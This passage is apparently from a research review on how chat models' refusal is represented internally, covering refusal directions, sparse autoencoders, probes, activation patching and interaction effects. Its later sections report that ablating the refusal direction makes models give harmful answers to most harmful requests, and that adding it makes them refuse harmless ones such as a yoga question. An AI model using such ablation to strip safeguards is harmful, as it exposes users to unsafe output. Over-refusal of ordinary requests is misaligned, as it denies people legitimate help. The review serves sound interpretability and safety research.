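# Refusal directions and competing internal features: how language models settle conflicts between trained behaviours

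## Background: conflicting training and how researchers read a model's internals

A chat model is a language model trained to answer users in dialogue. Refusal means declining a request, usually with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Much of the recent research on refusal concerns the *refusal direction*, a pattern in a model's internal activity. When researchers remove this pattern, the model stops refusing, and when they add it, the model refuses even harmless requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open-source chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Their result leaves open what determines the strength of the signal along that direction, especially when a request resembles both those the model has learned to answer and those it has learned to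 refuse.

### Two trained behaviours

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text. Developers then fine-tune it, continuing the training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful ones. Much of this stage relies on human annotators, who compare candidate responses so that training can make the ones they prefer more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For safety, developers add preference data about harmlessness. *SG-Bench* (2024), a study of how well safety training generalises, notes that the makers of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, also collected adversarial prompts with safe responses and trained the model directly on these demonstrations.

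The two aims conflict over a fair range of requests. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inherent tension" between helpfulness and harmlessness during training. Part of the problem is that annotators judge a response on several counts and often disagree, yet standard RLHF compresses their judgements into a single number, so a gain on one count can come with a loss on another. According to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), simply adding or reweighting safety feedback often produces a model that refuses more and helps less. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) also criticises single-number objectives, and adds that they can make training unstable. Wei and colleagues had already named the problem "competing objectives" in *Jailbroken* (2023) and proposed it as one of two reasons why safety training fails.

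Training adjusts the model's weights until its responses score well on the examples. Nobody has to write down which aim should win in a given case, and the rule the model applies to an unfamiliar request is a by-product of that adjustment.

The running example is a harmless request, "Develop a strategy for hugging a person". It comes from *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, which reports on a two-week research sprint in the MATS training programme. The researchers wrote three prompts by hand to be close to the border between refusal and compliance. The other two ask how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium and how to get a client to transfer money for a service. Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open chat model from Google, complies with the hugging request and starts with advice about how well one knows the person and what the local customs are. But the request resembles requests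 a model should decline in some ways. It asks for a "strategy", its target is a person, and it involves bodily contact without mentioning consent. A refusal would have been an *over-refusal*, the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Three hand-picked prompts can't show how often ordinary requests fall near the border, but they are useful for experiments because a small change inside the model can change whether it refuses, which makes the causes easier to find.

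### Inside a transformer

These chat models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called an *activation*. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running vector at each token position is the *residual stream*.

Every layer has two parts. The *attention heads* move information between positions: at each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, then adds a mixture of their contents in proportion to the weights. The *MLP block* (short for multi-layer perceptron) applies a nonlinear transformation to each position separately. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then, leaving out some normalisation steps, one layer does the following:

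$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into *logits*, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and converts them into probabilities for the next token. The first few tokens of the reply to the hugging prompt usually show whether the model is complying or refusing. Gemma's helpful answer opens with a heading about hugging, while a refusal is likely to open with "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

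Chat software also wraps each user message in a *chat template*, a fixed set of special tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Refusal researchers most often take their measurements at the template tokens that follow the instruction, because the activations there can contain information from the whole request before the model has produced any of its reply. Attention draws only on the current position and earlier ones, as shown by the subscript $1{:}i$ in the equation, so the activation at "strategy" contains nothing about hugging, which comes later in the sentence.

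Every component adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any layer equals the token's initial vector plus all the outputs so far. But each head and each MLP block computes its output nonlinearly from the stream before it, so information about a friendly greeting at one layer could change how strongly a later component responds to information about touching. The additive stream therefore doesn't imply that the model settles conflicts by addition.

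### Features, directions and dictionaries

The individual numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning. A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers have therefore turned to *features*, interpretable properties of the input or the planned output that the model represents across many numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes features, which are hypotheses about variables the model uses, from components such as attention heads, which are places where computation happens.

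In most of this work a feature is a *direction*, a vector $\phi$ of length one in the space of activations. The dot product $\phi^{\top}x$ measures how far an activation $x$ extends along it, and a large value means that the feature is strongly present. The *refusal signal* is this quantity for the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues obtained by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The *linear representation hypothesis*, in its strong version, holds that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

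$$x \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

In a weaker version, this is true of only some concepts. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples in which a model represents information nonlinearly or spreads it over several interacting subspaces. A model may also represent many more features than its activations have dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and pushing an activation along one of them slightly changes its projections onto others.

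An activation does not come with a list of its features, so researchers have to recover one. The usual instrument is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining entry by a learned direction and adds up the results. In the standard form, training minimises

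$$\lVert x - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises many or large entries, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. To find out what an entry stands for, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Often another language model does the labelling. For the hugging prompt, this gives labels such as "sexual content" and "social gesture".

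Such labels should be treated with caution. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features. A general feature may also fail to activate on some inputs because a more specific one has absorbed part of its direction. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting properties of the input. An SAE is also a separate network that approximates the chat model, so it may miss some of what the model computes.

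### What each tool measures

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers might train one on activations from a thousand requests, half of them harmful, to tell the two kinds apart. If it succeeds on new requests, the activations contain information about harmfulness that a weighted sum can extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that information can be present without being linearly decodable, so failure is less informative. Success can also mislead, because the probe may have picked up something that merely goes along with harmfulness, such as certain words, or may be flexible enough to fit noise. To check whether it is fitting noise, researchers commonly train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how accurate it still is.

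Probing does not affect how the model runs. With the other main tools, researchers change an activation during a run and compare the output with that of an unmodified run.

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. If adding the refusal direction makes Gemma refuse the hugging request, then increasing that direction is enough to cause a refusal in that context. A large multiple, however, can put the model into a state that no actual prompt would produce. *Directional ablation* removes an activation's component along a direction. If refusals then disappear, they depended on that component. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because the model may represent the same information elsewhere or have a second route to the same behaviour.

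In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on two prompts. They store an activation from a request that the model refuses, say at the last template token in a middle layer, and substitute it at the corresponding place while the model processes the hugging request. They then measure the change in an output score, such as the logit of a word that begins refusals minus the logit of a word that begins helpful answers. By patching one layer, head or position at a time, researchers can find where a difference between the two prompts affects the score. *Path patching* is a finer variant in which they replace only what one component passes to another.

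An *attribution graph* traces the computation for a single prompt. To build one, researchers first replace the model's MLP blocks with transcoders, which are more readable relatives of the SAE that learn to reproduce what an MLP block does to its input. The nodes are the features active on that prompt, and each link estimates how much one feature directly contributed to another. In the method Barez and colleagues describe, the attention weights stay fixed at their values from the original run. Such a graph can include information that attention carried from "hugging" to the end of the prompt, but it cannot show why the heads gave "hugging" that weight. If a model settles a conflict through attention, the graph will miss that step. Its links are also estimates from a substitute network, so researchers still have to test them by intervening on the model itself.

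### Reading information and showing its use

A successful probe shows that a property and a pattern of activity occur together, which is correlational evidence. Causal evidence comes from interventions. *Decodability is Not Causality*, by Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), illustrates how much the two can differ. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond incorrectly to factual statements, with "True" or "False" as the possible answers, and took an existing probe that reads truth from the model's activations. Using an SAE with 16,384 features, they ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to that feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

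The researchers then removed groups of features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features that appeared on both lists flipped 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading more than removing the shared ones did. The gap in flipped answers is partly due to how the features were selected, because shared features had to rank high for their influence on the answer. The gap also narrowed, to about 12 percent against 8.5, when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. In this small study of one task in one model, the probe's weights were clearly a poor guide to which features the answer depended on.

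*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, the information probes can read doesn't always match the information that affects the answer. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the activations that belonged to the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer. So even if a probe detected harm in the hugging request, that information might have played no part in the model's reply, and if the probe failed, the information might still have played a part.

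*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* sketches a rough sequence in which early-to-middle layers determine from the prompt whether to refuse, middle layers carry the result along the refusal direction, and later layers turn a strong signal into the words of a refusal. It calls the first and last stages "poorly understood". The causal evidence is best for the middle stage, which the interventions of Arditi and colleagues address. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that can steer a model towards or away from refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

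When a request calls for both trained behaviours, the model might choose between them by adding up separate contributions. Each feature of the hugging request would raise or lower the refusal signal by a fixed amount, and the total would determine whether the model refuses. Alternatively, the features could affect one another, so that signs of an ordinary friendly gesture reduce how much the mention of touching contributes to the refusal signal.

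## Theory: what adding up evidence predicts, and what structured computation predicts

An additive account of refusal treats the model's choice as a weighted sum of evidence. Let $f_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in a request, with zero meaning that the feature is absent, and let $w_i$ be its weight. Features that favour refusal have positive weights. *Benign-context features*, which mark an innocent reading such as a greeting or a social gesture, have negative ones. The refusal score and the probability of refusal are then

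$$s = b + \sum_i w_i f_i, \qquad P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The bias $b$ is the score of a request with none of these features. The score is in log-odds, so a score of zero means an even chance of refusal, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of refusal by about 2.7. If the model had only two opening tokens, one for refusing and one for complying, $s$ would be the refusing token's logit minus the complying token's logit.

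What makes this *additive competition* is that each weight stays the same whatever other features are present.

*Structured computation* covers any mechanism in which one feature changes the effect of another. The simplest case is a feature that scales another's weight. With $h$ for harm and $c$ for benign context,

$$s = b + w_h f_h + w_c f_c + v f_h f_c$$

If $v$ is negative, the benign context reduces the effective weight of harm from $w_h$ to $w_h + v f_c$. (Factorization machines are regression models that include such a product for every pair of features.) A more drastic mechanism is a *gate*, an upstream component that influences whether later refusal components become active. If the benign context closes the gate, even a harm feature at full strength can contribute nothing to refusal. Context can also act earlier, by affecting whether the harm feature forms. If the model represents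 "hugging" as a greeting from the start, it may never represent sexual contact, so even a purely additive later stage would have no harm evidence to add.

### A test with two cues

The accounts make different predictions about a request that contains a harmful cue and a benign one. The test is a *double difference*:

$$\Delta = s(\text{harm, benign}) - s(\text{harm}) - s(\text{benign}) + s(\text{neither})$$

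$\Delta$ is the effect of the benign cue when the harmful cue is present, minus its effect when the harmful cue is absent. Under additivity, both effects equal the benign weight, so $\Delta = 0$. Any other value is an *interaction*, the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects.

Suppose the bias is −4 and the harmful cue adds 6. The table gives the scores for an additive benign cue that contributes −3, and for benign cues that contribute nothing on their own but interfere with the harmful cue in different ways.

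| Benign cue | Neither | Harm only | Benign only | Both | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 3 | −4 | 2 | −7 | −1 | 0 |
| Cuts harm's weight to a quarter | −4 | 2 | −4 | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| Closes a gate | −4 | 2 | −4 | −4 | −6 |
| Stops the harm feature forming | −4 | 2 | −4 | −4 | −6 |

The bottom two rows are identical, so researchers cannot use scores alone to tell a closed gate from a harm feature that never formed. They would have to measure the harm feature in the combined request. It should be strong if a gate is blocking it, and weak or absent if the context prevented it from forming.

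The test is harder to run on real requests. Adding "as a greeting" to the hugging request supplies a benign cue, but it may also change how the model represents "hugging", in which case the two cues are no longer separate. Steering the features directly avoids this problem, but it can only test what happens after the point of intervention, not whether the harm feature would have formed.

Measuring zero interaction between one pair of cues is also weak evidence that the whole computation is additive. Opposite interactions can cancel, and three features can interact jointly even if no two of them do. With $n$ features there are $2^n - n - 1$ possible interactions among groups of two or more, or 1,013 for ten features.

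A non-zero double difference does not identify the mechanism either. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes connections between model components as AND, OR and ADDER gates. An AND gate is active only if all its inputs are, an OR gate is active if any of them is, and an ADDER gate sums them. With two inputs of 0 or 1, the double difference is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for ADDER. But it is also −1 when a benign cue vetoes a harmful one, as in "harm and not benign". To tell a veto from an OR gate, researchers need the scores for all four combinations of inputs, because the benign cue alone would activate an OR gate but has no effect when it acts as a veto.

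The distinction between OR and addition came up early in work on refusal, when a reader of patching experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat commented that refusal probably came from "ORing or summing together a variety of other features" for different kinds of harm. Refusals alone would hardly distinguish the two, because the model would usually refuse either way. With a bias of −4 and two harmful cues worth 6 each, a sum gives a score of 8 and a refusal probability of 0.9997, while an OR gate stays at 2, with a probability of 0.88.

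### Refusal rates and the choice of scale

The scores in the additive row of the table, −4, 2, −7 and −1, have a double difference of zero, but they convert to refusal rates of 0.018, 0.881, 0.001 and 0.269, which have a double difference of about −0.59. The benign cue subtracts 3 from the score whether or not the harmful cue is present. This lowers the refusal rate by 61 percentage points when the harmful cue is present and by less than two when it is absent, because the rate is already close to zero without the harmful cue. Someone who saw only the rates might wrongly conclude that the benign cue works by weakening the harmful one.

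Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1978, when Loftus's *On interpretation of interactions* argued that results in response probabilities mean little until one specifies how the probabilities map onto the underlying quantity. The argument covers interactions in which the lines on a plot do not cross. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) explains that these are "removable", meaning that they depend on the scale of measurement and do not support unambiguous conclusions about the underlying process. *Evaluation of removable statistical interaction for binary traits* (Satagopan and Elston, 2012) defines a statistical interaction as a departure from additivity on a specific scale. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* (Rohrer and Arslan) singles out yes-or-no outcomes and measures with a floor or ceiling as cases where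 interactions can appear or disappear with the choice of scale. Both apply to refusal rates, which summarize yes-or-no outcomes and cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

Some interactions survive any change of scale that preserves the order of the values. A medical context that lowered refusals of alarming requests but raised refusals of ordinary ones would be an example, because no such rescaling can reverse the direction of an effect. Another is an interaction in which a benign cue has exactly no effect alone, as in the lower rows of the table, because equal values stay equal on any scale. But it is difficult to establish that a cue has no effect when refusal rates are near zero. In a hundred requests, a refusal rate of 0.018 produces about two refusals and a rate of 0.001 most likely produces none, a difference that could easily be chance. Researchers who measure the logits can easily tell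 the corresponding scores of −4 and −7 apart.

Measuring log-odds or the refusal signal is therefore better than counting refusals. The measurement should come before any averaging across requests, because requests start from different biases, and averaging their refusal rates first can create an interaction that no individual request has. The refusal signal and the log-odds are also on different scales, so if later layers do not convert one into the other linearly, effects that add on one scale will not add on the other.

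### Why sums inside the model settle little

The refusal signal at the last layer always splits into contributions. If $r$ is the refusal direction, $x^{(0)}$ the initial vector at a token position and $o_k$ the output that component $k$ adds there, then

$$r^\top x = r^\top x^{(0)} + \sum_k r^\top o_k(\text{prompt})$$

This holds however the model makes its choice, and each $o_k$ may be nonlinear. For example, an attention head's contribution may already contain a product of two features, because the head multiplies content from another position by an attention weight. A chart of ten heads whose contributions add up to the refusal signal is therefore compatible with every row of the table. Evidence for additive competition would have to show that a head's contribution in response to "social gesture" stays the same whether or not the harmful cue is present.

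We also can't distinguish the two theories from the fact that a single direction controls refusal. The refusal signal is one number, which a computation can produce with or without gates. A score of −2.5 on the combined request could come from the reduced weight in the table's second row, or from a benign cue that always subtracts 4.5.

Measurements based on gradients are easier to misread. A gradient gives the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes slightly, and near any point a smooth function is approximately a sum of these effects. Take the second row of the table, written as $s = -4 + 6f_h(1 - 0.75f_c)$, with both cues present. The gradient is 1.5 for harm and −4.5 for the benign context. These values could be mistaken for additive weights, which would predict a score of 0.5 with both cues removed, or a refusal probability of 0.62. The true score is −4, a probability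 of 0.018. The error of 4.5 equals the size of the interaction. The error is much smaller for small changes. Weakening each feature by a tenth changes the score by −0.15 and +0.45 through the separate effects and by only −0.045 through the interaction.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a general version of this for activation patching. They apply the double difference to a component and to everything that bypasses it in the residual stream, and show that

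$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in what bypasses it, and $\bar{H}$ is the output score's curvature (its matrix of second derivatives), averaged over the region between the prompts. The interaction is zero if the effects of the component and the bypass add. It is also small when the prompts are very similar, even if the model is strongly nonlinear over longer distances. This explains an earlier result in which patching showed almost no interactions between prompts that differed only in whether a pronoun was "she" or "he".

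Researchers can patch a component from either prompt's run into the other's, and if components don't interact, both directions should rank the attention heads identically. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between the two rankings on a grammar task where the prompts differed by one word. On a name-completion task with less similar prompts, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Additivity between almost identical prompts therefore gives little reason to expect it between a plainly harmful request and a plainly harmless one, which is the contrast many refusal experiments use.

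Gradient-based searches for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task, have a related weakness. If two components feed an OR gate and both are active, a small change to either has no effect, so the search misses both. Chen and colleagues show that such a search misses every OR connection when it starts from the normal run and disrupts components, and every AND connection when it starts from a disrupted run and restores them. OR gates typically link backup routes for the same function, so if any one of several components is enough to trigger refusal, the first kind of search could miss them all.

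The name-completion task shows how large interactions can get. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". An earlier study had traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues disabled those 26, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by 4.75, but when they disabled all 144 it fell by only 3.68. Disabling the other 118 heads lowered the difference by 1.44 when the 26 were working and raised it by 1.08 when they were disabled. Because the effect changes direction, the choice of scale is unlikely to explain the interaction.

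The effects of some heads depended on other parts of the model. One backup head had an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after the researchers disabled the heads it backs up. Heads that detect a repeated name had almost no effect unless other parts of the circuit were processing a prompt with a repeated name. These results come from a small model with no refusal training, so they show only that transformers can contain strong interactions.

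Some evidence suggests that post-training, the stage in which models learn to follow instructions and refuse, increases interactions among a model's components. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, and concludes that post-trained models rely on more complex interactions. Patching two layers together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of patching each one alone. One of the study's measures, the reciprocal of the correct token's rank, is bounded between 0 and 1, so part of the excess could come from the measure's scale.

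### An earlier case: recalling facts

Research on how models recall facts had already raised the choice between addition and structure. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model, on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads attended to the subject and promoted things associated with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Others attended to the relation and promoted countries in general, as did the MLP blocks, and a third group of heads did both. The model answered "Italy" because all of these contributions supported it.

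They call this pattern the *additive motif* and set three conditions for it. Several components must independently raise the correct answer's score, they must differ in which other answers they raise, and together they must favour the correct answer even where a single component would not. In their example, a model decides whether a number is divisible by 6 by adding one point if it is divisible by 2 and one if it is divisible by 3, then answering "true" if the total exceeds 1.5. The result is a logical AND, so what looks like an AND gate in a model's decisions may be addition followed by a threshold.

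The motif concerns the components' contributions, and there is less complete evidence that the cues themselves have additive effects. Some results support independence. Some subject heads promoted "basketball" even for "Michael Jordan is from the country of", where it didn't help answer the prompt. Patching the main relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which suggests that their output didn't depend on the subject. But some subject heads did depend on the relation, because it influenced where they attended, and preliminary results suggested that relation heads in larger models were less independent of the subject. Contributions that add at the output can therefore depend on both cues. The task also differs from refusal because the subject and the relation both support the same answer.

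Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model could complete by repeating "Google" or recalling "Apple". It favoured the repeated answer in 96 percent of them. The factual answer gained most of its support indirectly, through suppression of the repeated one. Two attention heads, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10, attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, and accounted for about 70 percent of the total contribution against it. When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to that word by five, the factual answer won in 50 percent of cases instead of 4. Similarly, in a refusal conflict, a benign context might lead the model to answer by suppressing the signs of harm, without adding any support for a helpful answer.

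Ortu and colleagues measured each head's contribution to the logits. This showed which heads mattered, but not whether their contributions depended on other heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that they did for the same two heads on the name-completion task, where the heads suppress the correct name. Disabling a single earlier head halved their effect, from −1.25 to −0.62 for one and from −0.83 to −0.41 for the other.

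A replication by Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, confirmed the main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, after the researchers had removed many prompts on which the models did not know the fact. The findings held less well in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers found no similarly small group of decisive heads, and intervening on the most influential ones raised the share of factual answers only from 15 to 22 percent. They could not tell whether Llama spreads the computation over more heads or their method fails to find the important ones. Even in GPT-2 small, the intervention made factual answers prevail in only three subject areas, all related to products and technology, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator".

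The scale problem also appears in the replication, where Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with other opening words. GPT-2 small gave the factual answer on 6.3 percent of prompts with "Validate" and 1.9 percent with "Review". After the researchers increased the two heads' attention, these rates rose to 50.2 and 30.8 percent. The gap between the words grew from 4.4 to 19.3 percentage points, and the researchers suggest that the intervention amplifies the effect of the opening word. Calculated in log-odds from the same counts, however, the gap shrinks from 1.24 to 0.81.

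## Steering and ablation: how far refusal depends on a single direction

Competing features can affect whether a model refuses by raising or lowering the refusal signal only if refusal depends on that signal. Arditi and colleagues found evidence that it does by changing the signal while models ran and counting refusals. Later studies repeated the interventions with directions found in other ways, and several concluded that a single direction does not fully describe refusal.

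### Finding the direction

The 13 models come from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful instructions from four existing safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. At every layer $l$ and every template token $i$ after the instruction, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

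$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

The result is the *difference in means*. It points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them.

If activations are weighted sums of features, the difference in means is a weighted sum too. Write $\bar\alpha_j$ for the average strength of feature $j$ in a group. Then

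$$r = \sum_j \big(\bar\alpha_j^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar\alpha_j^{\,\text{harmless}}\big)\,\phi_j$$

Features that are equally strong in both groups cancel, and all others contribute. An intention to refuse would contribute, but so would the topic of crime or a difference in writing style between the datasets. A single direction can therefore combine many features.

Each combination of layer and token position yields its own vector, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160 candidates. To choose one, the researchers tested every candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They looked for the vector that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

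### Removing it and adding it

Let $r$ be the chosen vector and $\hat r$ the same vector scaled to length one. Directional ablation replaces each activation with

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x$$

which makes the refusal signal $\hat r^{\top}x'$ exactly zero. Arditi and colleagues did this at every token position and in every layer, after both the attention heads and the MLP block, so that no later component could restore the signal. For addition they used

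$$x' = x + r$$

at all token positions, but only in the layer that the vector came from. This raises the signal by the length of $r$. At the position where they had measured the vector, it also moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one, because $\nu + r = \mu$.

The tests used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A response without such phrases can still be harmless or incoherent, so they also used a classifier to check whether responses to the harmful instructions were unsafe. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones. Removing the direction lowered refusal rates and produced unsafe answers, and adding it made the models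 refuse harmless instructions. For example, the steered Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga poses can strain the body.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, repeated the removal in seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The rate of harmful answers, as scored by an automatic judge, rose from below 10 percent in every model to between 53 and 80 percent. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest rate after the removal.

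Removing the direction had little effect on most other abilities. In Llama-3 70B, Arditi and colleagues found that accuracy went from 79.9 to 79.8 percent on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and from 91.2 to 90.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. TruthfulQA scores fell consistently across models, including from 61.8 to 59.5 in Llama-3 70B. That test includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, so it overlaps with subjects that models tend to refuse to discuss.

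### What "necessary and sufficient" covers

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary for refusal because removing it largely stops models from refusing harmful requests, and sufficient because adding it makes models refuse harmless ones. Both claims describe the results of interventions on particular sets of prompts.

Adding the direction is enough to cause refusal when the addition is large. The added vector is as long as the full average gap between the model's activations on plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests. The researchers add it at every token, including early ones where the natural gap may be quite different. The yoga example therefore shows what a model does once the signal is high, but not how high the signal would be for a borderline request such as the one about hugging.

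The way the vector was chosen also limits the conclusion. The final tests used fresh prompts, so the vector's success is unlikely to be an accident of the validation set. But picking the most effective of 160 candidates does not show that the other 159 are ineffective, and it leaves directions outside the candidate set untested. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof. For some models, few candidates are usable. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Wollschläger and colleagues found only one that could reliably cause refusals with acceptably small side effects.

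An effect on refusal also does not show what the direction represents. If a model refuses because it classifies a request as harmful, erasing either that classification or the later signal that triggers refusal will stop the refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple meaning. Other researchers have since reported a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction.

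### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues searched from the start for directions by their effects on the model's behaviour. They kept the model's weights fixed and used gradient descent to adjust a vector until it met two requirements. Adding larger multiples of it had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

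On average, removing the optimised directions suppressed refusal about as well as removing the difference in means, with smaller side effects. Removing the difference-in-means direction from Gemma 2 2B lowered its TruthfulQA score by 8.0 points, compared with 4.4 for the optimised direction. The difference in means evidently includes some information unrelated to refusal, as one would expect from an average over many features.

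The researchers then looked for whole regions of such directions. A *cone* with basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, all of length one and at right angles to each other, is the set

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With two basis vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them, and with three it is one eighth of three-dimensional space. The coefficients cannot be negative because a negative multiple of a refusal direction would work against refusal. The researchers trained the basis so that every vector in the cone would have the required effects, then tested 256 random vectors from each cone. They found effective cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, though the weakest vectors became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions. The researchers suggest that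 this is because their activations have more room for perpendicular directions, with 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest.

A single refusal mechanism could produce much the same pattern as up to five separate ones. Suppose later layers respond only to the activation's component along one direction $w$, and that the activation otherwise contains nothing relevant. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between $w$ and a tested direction, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Adding $\alpha$ units of the tested direction raises the component along $w$ by $\alpha c$. Removing the tested direction leaves a fraction $1 - c^2$ of that component.

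Suppose five perpendicular vectors all make the same angle with $w$, with $c^2 = 1/5$ for each. Adding enough of any one of them can cause refusal, and removing any one lowers the component along $w$ by a fifth. If the model was only just refusing, that reduction could be enough to stop the refusal. Vectors in the middle of the cone lie closer to $w$ and have larger effects than the basis vectors at its edges, which fits the observation of Wollschläger and colleagues that the basis vectors tend to lose effectiveness first. The calculation assumes a single removal, whereas the researchers remove a direction at every layer, so it illustrates the possibility but doesn't predict actual rates.

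There is also some evidence that the vectors differ in what they affect. For each prompt, the researchers compared the best result from several vectors in Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone with the best of the same number of randomly varied responses under one fixed direction. Varying the direction had more effect when there were few attempts, but random variation in the responses mattered more when there were many.

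### Independence under intervention

Perpendicular directions are independent only in a limited sense. If $r^{\top}v = 0$, then removing $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged:

$$r^{\top}\big(x - v\,v^{\top}x\big) = r^{\top}x$$

The equation holds at the point of removal, but the next attention head or MLP block receives an altered activation, and its output can have a component along $r$. For example, if the model uses $v$ in layer 5 to compute $r$ in layer 10, removing $v$ weakens $r$ even though the two directions are at right angles.

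To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues found an effective refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and removed each of the two in turn on 128 harmful instructions. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, *representational independence*. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it over a set of layers if, in every one of those layers,

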